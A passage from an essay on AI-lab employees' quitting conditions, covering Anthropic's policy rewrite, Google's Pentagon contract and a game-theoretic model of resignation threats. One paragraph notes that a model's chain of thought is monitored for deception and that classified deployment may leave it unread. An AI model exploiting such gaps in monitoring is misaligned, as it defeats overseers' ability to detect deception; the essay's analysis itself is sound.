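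Ariely has also faced allegations about his research, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal*. They centre on other work, but it would be unwise to rely on this study alone. If its pattern holds, an employee who sets her own red lines will do better than one who sets none, but her lines will be too lenient. To counter this, she could start from a colleague's list or a template and justify each change. The students' deadlines also carried a penalty and fell within a single term. A quitting condition has to last for years, and the only penalty for ignoring it is whatever she or her friends impose.

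### The case against fixed lines

Unlike Ulysses, who knew what the Sirens would do, an employee who writes a list of red lines in 2023 has to guess what will tempt her company in 2026, and she may choose the wrong lines.

Demis Hassabis spent years negotiating with Google over DeepMind's independence, hoping for an arrangement that would keep the technology safe without depending on trust. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him and the company, he calls it unrealistic to fix bright lines years ahead because "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". He had also stopped believing in safety boards, which he thought would probably fail at the crucial moment. He decided his effort was better spent earning trust inside Google, so that he could take part when a safety question came up. Hassabis was talking about a company's charter, but his reasoning applies at least as well to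 a list of red lines that one researcher wrote in her first week.

The employee who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has made a more detailed case, based on working under the old one. A rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but he thinks they often didn't, and then it gets in the way of doing the right thing. The old policy had focused the company's security work on protecting model weights, and he suspects that this drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. The policy also implied that the most capable models needed defences against theft by states, which he thinks nobody could build in the time available without pausing for years.

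The old policy was also based on the assumption that a model would visibly pass from safe to dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its model was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now expects a long period in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Someone whose red line is "the company releases a dangerous model" could spend years unable to tell whether it has been crossed.

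He also found that a strict line puts pressure on the people who must decide whether it has been crossed. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally if it found that a model had passed certain thresholds. He felt enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls, but he disliked the pressure and wanted risk reports that could describe a risk without triggering a penalty for admitting it.

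The same thing can happen to one person. If an employee has committed to resigning when her line is crossed, and resigning would cost her a million dollars in unvested shares, she has a financial reason to conclude that it hasn't been crossed. She may see less clearly than a colleague who never drew a line and can call a decision bad without having to resign.

Some of his argument doesn't apply to an individual employee. His main worry is that a careful company that stops alone will lose the lead to careless ones. If an employee quits over a badly drawn line, the company loses one person and she loses a job, which she can usually replace. Changing a company's policy also means arguing with its board, colleagues and outside critics. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its commitments at will, because he first pushed for the new policy in February 2025 and getting it through took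 about a year. An employee can change her own line quickly, without having to persuade anyone else.

### Turner's reply

Hassabis told an interviewer that Google's principles had not changed, and that at their heart they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner, who left Google DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, responds that this is not a principle. He thinks a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. A company that promises only to weigh benefits against harms can never break its promise, because the company itself decides which is greater.

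Google's 2018 principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons, and by Turner's account this led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year. In February 2025, the company removed those prohibitions. They had constrained Google, but only until it no longer wanted them. Turner can point to the dropped bid as evidence that the prohibitions worked, while Hassabis can reply that by 2025 he thought the world had become more dangerous and they no longer suited it.

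Turner also argues that Hassabis's doubt about boards applies to his alternative, a person at the table. If a board would fail at the critical moment, so would that person, who faces the same pressure with less transparency and has shares, friendships and a self-image tied to the company. This seems right, but it shows only that judgement is unreliable under pressure. A rule may still be worse than judgement if its author drew the line in the wrong place.

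The disagreement partly comes down to two quantities. Let $m$ be the share of triggered lines that turn out to be misplaced, so that leaving would be a mistake. Let $t$ be the share of well-placed lines that the employee would talk herself out of if she relied on her judgement at the time. Suppose, generously, that her judgement spots every misplaced line. Then obeying the rule is a mistake in a share $m$ of cases, and using her judgement is a mistake in a share $t(1-m)$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rule does better when

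$$m < \frac{t}{1+t}$$

Someone who would talk herself out of one sound line in five should follow her rule only if fewer than one line in six is misplaced. Someone as pliable as the participants who received the unethical request, who would talk herself out of 77 per cent of sound lines, should follow it only if fewer than about 43 per cent are misplaced. This threshold never exceeds one half. So if lines drawn in advance are more likely than not to be in the wrong place, as Hassabis says, she should rely on her judgement at the time, however weak-willed she is.

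Turner would presumably reject the assumption that the two mistakes are equally bad. If staying when she should have left is $k$ times as bad as leaving when she should have stayed, the condition becomes $m < kt/(1+kt)$. If $k$ is three, someone who would talk herself out of one line in five should follow her rule as long as fewer than three lines in eight are misplaced. How bad it is for one researcher to stay too long is debatable, since the company will often do the same thing without her.

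Hassabis's "probably" also refers to lines drawn years ahead for a whole company. An employee can lower $m$ by drawing narrower lines and redrawing them more often. "No risk report before release" is less likely to be misplaced than "no models above capability X", because it doesn't depend on a forecast of the technology. It could still go wrong, for example if the reports became a formality and a better practice replaced them.

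### Review dates, witnesses and yellow lines

A review lowers $m$ by removing outdated lines, and it also serves as the rehearsal that helps if-then plans. To avoid relaxing sound lines as well, she can let any tightening take effect at once but delay any loosening by six months, with the old wording governing anything that happens in between. The delay lets her correct a mistaken line without being able to excuse an event by rewriting the rule afterward.

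Turner's own proposal for military contracts at Google used a similar device. The proposal included a review body of senior staff that could advise but not veto. The company could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing the body's outstanding findings of non-compliance. If Congress passed substantial laws on the same subject, the chief scientist could retire the standards with the support of a large majority of the body. Turner thinks a principle should resist second thoughts, but he still allowed for revision and tried to make it slow and visible.

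If an employee shares her list with an outside witness, someone else can hold her to it. The witness can also keep the dated description of how the company worked. The most useful question for the witness to ask is probably "What would you have said about this on the day you wrote the list?", since it separates what the employee meant then from what she thinks now. The answer is easier to find if they kept the invented cases they used to test the wording. If the employee decided in 2024 that a launch to one large customer counted as a release, she will find it awkward to decide otherwise in 2026.

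A colleague is a poor witness because her standards may shift as much as the employee's. A friend outside the company avoids that problem, but she may be too kind to press the point, and she can't tell drift from learning on her own. If the employee says new evidence changed her mind about a risk, the friend can ask whether the employee would have accepted that evidence before taking the job, and whether any of it points the other way. Both should be worried if the evidence has only ever made it easier to stay.

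Yellow lines help with the pressure that the Anthropic employee described. An employee who must resign once she admits that a line has been crossed has a strong reason not to admit it. She can admit it more easily if she then only has to spend a weekend thinking and write to a friend. In the testing example, she might set a yellow line at 900 hours and a red one at 500 before the first cut. The company would cross the yellow line at the third release and the red line at the fourteenth, which gives her eleven releases in which to object.

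A yellow line commits the employee only to thinking, so each decision to stay may make the next one more familiar. She can reduce this effect by writing down, every time she stays, what further change would make her leave, and giving the note to her witness. If the first note says 800 hours, the next 700 and the third 600, the witness can see that she keeps moving her limit before the company reaches it. She might never notice this from reading only her latest note.

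## What happened when lines were reached at Anthropic and Google?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Hatfield-Dodds, who had written that he would quit over a severe or willful violation of that policy, stayed. In April, the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, on terms that did not rule out autonomous weapons. Several leaders of Google's AI research had pledged in 2018 never to support such weapons, and they stayed too. Hatfield-Dodds has publicly explained his reasoning, but according to Alex Turner, the Google leaders who signed the pledge have not.

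### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, set out the steps leading to a pause. Anthropic tested each notably more capable model against thresholds, such as being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If it couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed and apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If it couldn't do that immediately, it would use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the worry was theft, delete the model's weights. In the meantime, it would pause training of any model that matched that model's capabilities until the security measures were ready.

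Anthropic had written very little about the next level, ASL-4, promising only to describe its safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them. This was the vaguest part of the promise, though it might have required a pause lasting years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". An appendix about competitors still contains a conditional promise to delay. It covers "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development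 and deployment until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them.

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic trains such a model without adequate safeguards and believes a rival is three months behind. Under version 2.2, it would have had to stop until the safeguards were ready or amend the policy. Under version 3.0, it can continue if it doesn't regard three months as a significant lead, but it must explain its decision in a risk report. If the explanation relies heavily on the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

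Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which weakened the case it could make to other companies and governments. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on safety. Finally, one company might be unable to build the safeguards required at higher levels. For example, a study by the research institute RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The policy adds that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

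Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and no model had required a pause by the time the company removed its promise. Two weeks earlier, in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) had reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, though this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Even if the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have needed only the level of security it already claimed to have and a written argument about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company therefore changed the rule before it had to choose between obeying and breaking it. This was more honest than waiting for the last moment, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have paused.

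### Had Anthropic violated the policy?

A reader of Hatfield-Dodds's list later asked him why the rewrite didn't count as a willful violation. The reader saw one possible answer, that Anthropic had followed a procedure it had set in advance for changing the policy. But the reader would be surprised if Hatfield-Dodds thought the procedure was what made Anthropic good, when the company was predictably going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. If the rewrite wasn't a violation even in spirit, the reader couldn't see what would be, short of Hatfield-Dodds concluding that Anthropic was bad for the world, which was already a separate line on his list.

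Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". With the unstated steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

1. His line is about violating the policy, or misleading the public about it.
2. The policy allowed for revision. Version 2.2 made it part of one official's job to propose updates to the board.
3. Anthropic revised the policy openly, so it did not violate it.
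4. A bad revision might still cross his lines about Anthropic being net bad for the world or about the integrity of its leaders.
5. This revision was a good one, so it crossed neither.

The fifth step depends on his judgement. He said he objected to version 2 because following it "would not actually lead to good outcomes", not because of its cost. Governments had done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had only minimal safety commitments. His reasoning is close to the company's. He may well be right, but an employee who comes to agree with his employer about a dropped promise can't easily tell whether he has learned something or drifted toward the employer's view. A witness could have asked him what he would have said in 2023 about a policy without the pause, and perhaps somebody did.

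He also gave five examples of what he would count as a willful or serious violation:

- going ahead on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, without the approval of the board and the trust;
- breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead;
- knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report;
- redacting too much from the risk reports that outside reviewers see;
- retaliating against someone who reports a breach of the policy.

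These conditions are more specific than a general loss of trust, and some would be easier to detect than others. Hatfield-Dodds is well placed to catch a misleading report, since the new policy gives most staff the final unredacted version. An employee who suffered retaliation would know it, and the policy also says that Anthropic won't use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Reviewers would see over-redaction and may comment on it publicly, but Anthropic has to use a reviewer only when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. In February, it said that its current models did not require this.

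The promise to delay when in the lead is the weakest trigger of the five. It no longer applies once Anthropic stops believing it is in the lead, and the employee who led the rewrite thinks it is very hard to know what models and safeguards competitors have. He also rates both the upside and the downside of these commitments as "pretty low". A company could go ahead with an unsafe model without breaking the promise if it sincerely thought the race was close.

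The reader's objection still applies to all five. A company that can amend a promise will usually keep it while doing so is easy and amend it when it expects that to become difficult. Violations then happen only when leaders are careless or would rather break the promise in secret than change it openly. A red line that is crossed only when the company breaks a promise therefore protects against carelessness and concealment, but not against leaders who openly, and perhaps sincerely, decide that the promise was a mistake, as happened in February.

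Four of Hatfield-Dodds's five examples refer to provisions that version 3 introduced, so they couldn't have been violations when he first wrote the line. The line's contents had changed with the document. By July 2026, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed nine versions since September 2023, four of them later than the February rewrite. Some of the later changes strengthened oversight. The 29 April version, for instance, let the trust request an external review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But a person whose line refers to "our RSP" accepts whatever each new version contains.

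Earlier amendments show how a shortfall can lead to a looser rule. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed a few small lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it had not designed tests in another area to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. The new version it released that day extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. A three-day delay is not a sensible reason to resign, and the word "severe" in Hatfield-Dodds's line means he would not have to. But if he had looked only for violations, he would have seen a trivial one in 2024 and none in 2026, when the change was far larger.

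Another reader focused on the second half of the condition, about misleading the public. This reader guessed that most people had taken the promise not to release dangerous systems to mean "we won't do this", and not "we won't do this… unless we publicly change our mind first". The reader thought Anthropic had misled the public by leaving this confusion uncorrected when it could easily have cleared it up. If people had instead been right to take the promise as permanent, the rewrite broke an implied promise to keep it. On this argument, Hatfield-Dodds had to accept that Anthropic had met his condition, show that the public had always known the promise was revisable, or deny that there was any implied promise to keep it.

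*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The employee who led the rewrite concedes that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and says that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He adds that the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. That warning supports the claim that Anthropic made no implied promise, but it is a much weaker answer to the charge of misleading people, because few readers noticed it.

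The charge then depends on whether leaving a misunderstanding alone counts as misleading. It often does when the person who could correct the mistake knows about it and benefits from it. People dispute what Anthropic's leaders knew, and whether the wording of the condition requires the misleading to be severe or willful. The distinction between updating and violating doesn't settle this, since a company can update its policy properly after years of letting people misread it. I would rank this objection above the one about violation.

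### Wording that would have decided it

The table applies several possible versions of the condition to the events of 24 February.

| I will quit if Anthropic… | Crossed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| acts against the version of the RSP in force | No known breach | The company changed the text first |
| removes the promise to pause until safeguards are ready | Yes | Only the conditional promise about competitors remains |
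| removes that promise before a law replaces it | Yes | No federal law required such a pause |
| weakens the RSP in a way I think is bad | Not for Hatfield-Dodds | He thinks version 3 is better |
| weakens the RSP without six months' public notice | Yes | Anthropic published the text on the day it took effect |
| knowingly leaves the public with a false idea of the RSP | Disputed | It depends on what the leaders knew |

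The second wording would have given a quick, clear answer, but it would have forced Hatfield-Dodds to resign over a change he supported. He might reasonably say that this is why he never wrote it. But readers who took his published line as a sign that somebody inside would defend the pause were relying on the second wording, and his line was closer to the first. The wording about notice is a useful compromise because it lets the company change its policy while giving staff and outsiders six months to object. It would have applied to the rewrite without requiring anyone to decide whether version 3 was an improvement.

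### A restriction that Anthropic kept

The day after the new policy took effect, Turner read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to remove two restrictions from an existing contract. The restrictions barred the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful use" and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that could drive away other customers. Anthropic refused the next day. The Pentagon carried out its threat, and Anthropic went to court.

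In the same week, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause and accepted heavy losses to keep its contract terms. Perhaps its leaders still believed in the contract terms and no longer believed in the pause. The contract terms were also easier to defend because the outside demand came with a deadline and everyone would have seen Anthropic give in, which was not true of the pause.

### What Google's researchers had promised

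Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the promise that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes. In 2018, Google listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. That year, many AI researchers also signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology. The pledge called on governments to pass laws against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Because no such laws existed, signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

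The pledge has more than 5,000 signatories. Besides Hassabis, Legg, Dean and DeepMind itself, they include Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research, and Jay Yagnik, who leads large parts of Google's AI work. Anyone can see who signed, but the pledge sets no review date.

Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, said in April that he was very disappointed. He guessed that Google feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, but stressed that he had no inside information. For anyone who had signed the pledge, this was the time for a yellow line, because Google had deleted its own version of their promise. They had almost fifteen months before the contract to ask what the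 company would now refuse.

### Turner's campaign

Much of what follows comes only from Turner. He wrote that he never quotes private words without permission and that readers should weigh his descriptions accordingly, since they can't verify them. The press reported independently on the petition, the Pentagon's hesitation and the contract.

Turner first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to US immigration agencies, after federal agents killed two people in January 2026. He wrote to Dean, who had criticised the agencies publicly, and Dean suggested emailing Hassabis, Sundar Pichai (Google's chief executive) and the head of Google's cloud business. None of the three replied. When the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic became public, Turner shifted his efforts to keeping Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had refused.

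He posted in Google DeepMind's discussion channel, then wrote privately to the more than 125 people who reacted with a heart. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the same lines. To improve the petition's chances, the organisers left out protection for non-Americans, although many signers wanted it. Turner came to regret conceding this point before any negotiation had begun.

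In March, Dean and others from Google DeepMind signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. He was the only Google executive to publicly break the company's silence. Microsoft made its own filing, but Google did not. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests and because its employees had now signed the brief. The 2018 protests were still affecting a negotiation eight years later, well after Google had deleted the principles that came out of them.

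Turner thought losing Dean would matter more to Google than losing a hundred ordinary engineers. He also reasoned that Dean would need an exact demand if he confronted Pichai, since "don't sign a bad deal" would produce a bad contract that looked better. Turner spent his holidays drafting one. The 25-page proposal would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance with the rule on force. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked for the legal memoranda that made each use lawful, and then decided.

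Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean chair the review body described in the document. Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April, he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to people who reported to them, who liked the proposal but told him he would hear nothing for months. The senior staff didn't answer his last message. Turner says there may have been a legitimate reason he doesn't know about. He had circulated a memo arguing that the leadership would sign such a deal, but he says senior managers told him throughout March not to worry, because the leadership cared about these issues and would not sign one.

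Something similar happened outside Google. On 25 February, Turner asked Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, to make a statement. Russell said from the stage at the end of a conference in Paris that day that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic, if there was time. According to Turner, the poll never took place and no statement followed. Russell and the association's interim director had both signed an international call for AI red lines five months earlier. That call asks governments to act, so neither broke its terms, but it evidently didn't oblige signatories to do anything when a government took the opposing side.

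### The contract

On 27 April, the press reported that Google had signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees had just written to Pichai asking him to refuse classified work altogether. The parties agreed that the system was "not intended for", and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. But the agreement gave Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it required Google to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request. Turner says he learned of the agreement from a Signal group at a quarter to midnight, and that Google never announced it internally.

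The restriction reads much like the one in Turner's proposal, and both rely on the vague word "appropriate". But Turner's version would have let somebody outside the Pentagon find out whether the human control was real, and let Google decline a use that failed the test. The contract states a shared intention but removes the means of acting on it. Google's management told staff that offering commercial models "with industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security.

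Google does sometimes refuse military work. On 11 February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg. Google officially cited a lack of resources. The reviewers could object to the contest's stated purpose, whereas a contract for any lawful purpose gives them no particular use to review. Turner concludes that executives who would have balked at a weapons project will never have to consider one.

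He also thinks the deal weakens a safety measure unrelated to weapons policy. Google DeepMind's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes as it works through a task, for signs of deception. Turner expects the classified version to run on servers with no link back to Google, where by default nobody trained for this would be reading the notes. He is guessing at the arrangement, and the Pentagon could train its own staff. An employee at Google DeepMind might well have drawn a red line at releasing a model into a setting where the company's own safety checks don't apply. She would then have had reason to ask whether the contract crossed it, whatever she thought about weapons.

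### What a pledge-signer could say

A signer who wants to stay has a fair defence in the texts. The pledge is about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and Google sold a general-purpose model that, under the contract, is not intended for such weapons. If the Pentagon still uses it for them, it goes against what both parties agreed, and the responsibility is the Pentagon's. Selling the model does not mean Google supports every use of it, just as a firm that sells lorries to an army does not support everything the army does with them.

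Unlike the lorry firm, a signer at Google has promised not to support one particular use of her product, autonomous weapons. Her customer wants them. Turner points out that the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marines. Google's agreement with the Pentagon also leaves the company unable to object. The defence that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it works best when the use is unlikely, or when the seller would find out and could stop, and neither is true here.

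The word "support" is too vague to settle whether signers have broken the pledge. If it covers only deliberate work on a weapon, no signer has obviously done so. But if it also covers supplying a buyer who is likely to use the product in a weapon, every signer who works on Gemini, Google's main AI model, has arguably been in breach since April. A pledge not to work for any company that supplies AI to a military on terms permitting autonomous weapons would have been clear, but far fewer executives would have signed it.

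Turner's three options for a signer were to explain how staying fits the pledge, renounce it or quit. Hassabis has come closest to explaining. In the interview where he said Google's principles had not changed, he also argued that a more dangerous world meant Google needed to work with governments. That is a reason for selling to armies, but he didn't mention the pledge when he gave it, and he was answering a question about the company's earlier promises, not about this contract. If he thinks events have overtaken the pledge, he could renounce it openly and would lose little by doing so.

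Dean is harder to judge. He took a public risk over Anthropic that no other Google executive took. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign over Google's own contract, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding term. That inference is shaky because the Pentagon was demanding the same open terms from all its AI suppliers, so Dean could have pushed hard and got nothing, or got only the sentence about what the system "should not" do. The known facts are that he signed the pledge, Google signed the contract, and he was still at Google when Turner published his account.

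Turner knows of one other person who left over the deal. René Mayrhofer, a director of platform security for Android, said that "management has lost its moral compass" and planned to serve out his notice until August. Others may have left quietly, and the 600 who signed the letter to Pichai had not promised to leave. Turner left without another job lined up and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He had realised in February that Google would probably sign, and he thinks he would have stayed a few more months if it hadn't. He had written 25 pages on what Google should refuse and had forecast whether he would leave that year, but he mentions no written condition for quitting. When the contract came, he found he couldn't do any more work.

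## When does a threat to leave change a company's decision?

Turner's plan for Google depended on its leaders believing they would lose Jeff Dean if they signed the Pentagon contract. As far as Turner could tell, Dean never told them so. If he had, they would still have had to decide whether he meant it, and whether keeping him was worth more than the contract.

### A simple model

Let $B$ be what a company expects to gain by crossing an employee's red line, and $L$ what it would lose if she left. Let $p$ be the company's estimate of the chance that she would carry out her threat. (The letter had a different meaning in the earlier formula about outsiders.) The company crosses the line if

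$$B > pL$$

All three quantities are the company leaders' estimates, so a bluff they believe has as much effect as a sincere threat, and a threat they haven't heard has none.

Suppose crossing the line is worth $100 million to the company. All figures in the table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Who threatens to leave | $L$ | $p$ | $pL$ | Does the company cross? | $p$ needed to stop it |
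|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junior researcher | 2 | 50% | 1 | Yes | None is high enough |
| Fifty engineers | 150 | 10% | 15 | Yes | 67% |
| One hard-to-replace leader | 600 | 25% | 150 | No | 17% |

The junior researcher can't stop the company even if her managers are certain she will leave. The engineers could stop it only if managers expected about two-thirds of them to leave, but managers expect one in ten to. The leader succeeds even though her managers think she is probably bluffing.

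If the company would gain only 10 million by skipping a risk report and launching early, the engineers' threat is enough to change its decision at 10 per cent. Staff who can't stop a large contract may therefore be able to protect a testing procedure, which is a reason to write red lines about procedure. But the decisions that safety staff most want to stop are often worth the most to the company.

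A company can also cross the line and pay the person to stay. If the leader in the table would accept an extra 50 million, the company can sign its contract, pay her, and still come out 50 million ahead. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an engineer at Google DeepMind described large retention and equity bonuses for some colleagues. Hatfield-Dodds's rule that he won't count his pay as a reason to stay was meant to protect his judgement, but it would also protect his leverage if his managers believed it.

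### Why leave once it is done?

Managers often have good reason to think that $p$ is low. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear deterrence, described a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would rather not do when the time comes. People make threats to prevent an event, so if it happens anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the person who made it worse off.

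Suppose an employee scores the possible outcomes out of ten. She gives a 10 to staying at a company that respects her red line. If the company crosses it, she gives staying a 4, because she keeps her work, colleagues and shares, and leaving a 1. Before the decision, she says she will leave if the company crosses the line. Once it has, she stays because she scores staying higher than leaving. Managers who can guess her scores will expect this and go ahead. She may have been sincere, but making the threat more firmly wouldn't have changed her scores.

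Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom of choice where the other side can see it. In this example, the employee needs something that raises the value of leaving relative to staying by at least three points, and her managers need to know about it.

Some employees would want to leave if the company crossed their red line, because the job would become unbearable. When such an employee says she will quit, game theorists usually call it a warning rather than a threat, because she is only telling the company what she will want to do. An employee with savings and another job offer is also easy to believe, because leaving is more likely to be in her own interest.

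An employee might carry out a threat to quit for several reasons, the most obvious being to protect her reputation. Someone who will have to bargain again has a reason to keep her word now. But an employee who resigns won't bargain with that company again, so most of the benefit goes to colleagues, whose own threats become easier to believe. A well-known researcher may carry the reputation to her next job, but hardly anyone will remember whether a junior engineer kept her word. A future employer might even prefer people who don't make threats.

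A public promise makes staying more embarrassing. The Google leaders who signed the 2018 weapons pledge did so in front of thousands of people, but the embarrassment evidently didn't move them to resign when the company signed the contract. Their pledge never mentioned resigning, and a promise that did would be harder to back out of. Turner thinks signers who stay also make the next promise from safety staff less believable, because companies learn that people don't follow through.

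A deposit would directly change what an employee gains or loses by staying. She could give 500,000 dollars to a lawyer and, if the company crossed her line, get it back by leaving within 60 days. Otherwise, the lawyer would give it to a cause she dislikes. She has to give up control of the money but be able to recover it by leaving, since money she would lose either way gives her no reason to go. Few people could afford a deposit that matched their unvested shares. Someone would also have to rule on whether the company had crossed the line, and if she had drawn it in the wrong place, she would have to choose between resigning for a bad reason and losing the deposit. Neither Hatfield-Dodds nor Carlsmith has described making such a deposit.

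Past sacrifices can affect whether managers believe a threat to leave. Someone who has already given up shares to leave one company in protest has shown that she may do it again. Her earlier sacrifice doesn't change how she values staying or leaving now, but managers can use it to estimate those values.

Integrity is the remaining answer. Turner resigned with no other job because he found he couldn't work for Google any longer, but he was one research scientist among hundreds, and he describes no advance threat that Google's leaders could have weighed. Managers can't easily see integrity beforehand, and many people overestimate their own. In the experiment in which participants received an unethical request, only 23 per cent refused or reported it. If managers used that figure for $p$, the threat from the leader in the table would still stop the company, with an expected loss of 138 million,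 but the threat from the fifty engineers would not, with an expected loss of about 35 million.

These reasons can add up. If the employee would lose two points by breaking a public promise and another one and a half from the damage to her reputation, together they close the three-point gap without a deposit. Her managers may not count these losses themselves, so it helps if she tells them.

### Empty threats and spent ones

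Suppose managers see a 40 per cent chance that the leader in the table is resolute and would leave nine times out of ten if they crossed her line. Otherwise, they think, she would leave one time in ten. Their overall estimate of $p$ is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$$

and the expected loss is 252 million. The company has a chance to gain 300 million by crossing her line, so it goes ahead, and she stays. Managers now think it much less likely that she is resolute:

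$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.07$$

Their new estimate of $p$ is about 16 per cent, which makes the expected loss 93 million. The next time, only 100 million is at stake, but that is still more than the expected loss, so the company goes ahead again. Her threat would have changed this decision if she hadn't already made an empty one over a decision she couldn't have changed.

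A safety employee who threatens to quit and then stays might recover some credibility with a good explanation, for instance that the event had not really crossed her line. But managers know that she has a strong incentive to find such an explanation. If she isn't going to leave over an issue, she will do better to argue about it without mentioning resignation.

Once an employee carries out her threat to leave, the company suffers the loss but no longer has to consider her when it makes decisions. Several DeepMind employees resigned over Google's military agreements in the autumn of 2026, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had been there three years, and Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, which relays a BBC report. Kirsch had publicly attacked the Pentagon contract when Google signed it,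 calling its restrictions "meaningless weasel words". By October, his resignation could no longer affect the decision to sign, but it could affect later decisions if Google's leaders took it as a sign that others would follow.

Schelling suggested dividing a large threat into smaller ones, so that the person making it can show early on that she means it. An employee could first refuse to work on the disputed project, then move to another team, and resign only if the company continues. The first two steps are smaller sacrifices than resigning, and each gives managers evidence that she will take the next. She also stays at the company longer, but the approach only works if the decision takes long enough for her to get through the steps.

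### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

Staff at OpenAI made a far larger threat in November 2023 and quickly got most of what they wanted. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to resign. About 500 of the roughly 770 staff had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day 747 had signed, or 97 per cent of the staff, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

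The letter demanded that the board resign and that Altman return along with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president. Mobile World Live reported that it also asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as independent directors. The board had not given way when the Irish Times published its report. Late on Tuesday, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board chaired by Taylor. One of the directors who had dismissed Altman stayed on the board, and Hurd was not appointed.

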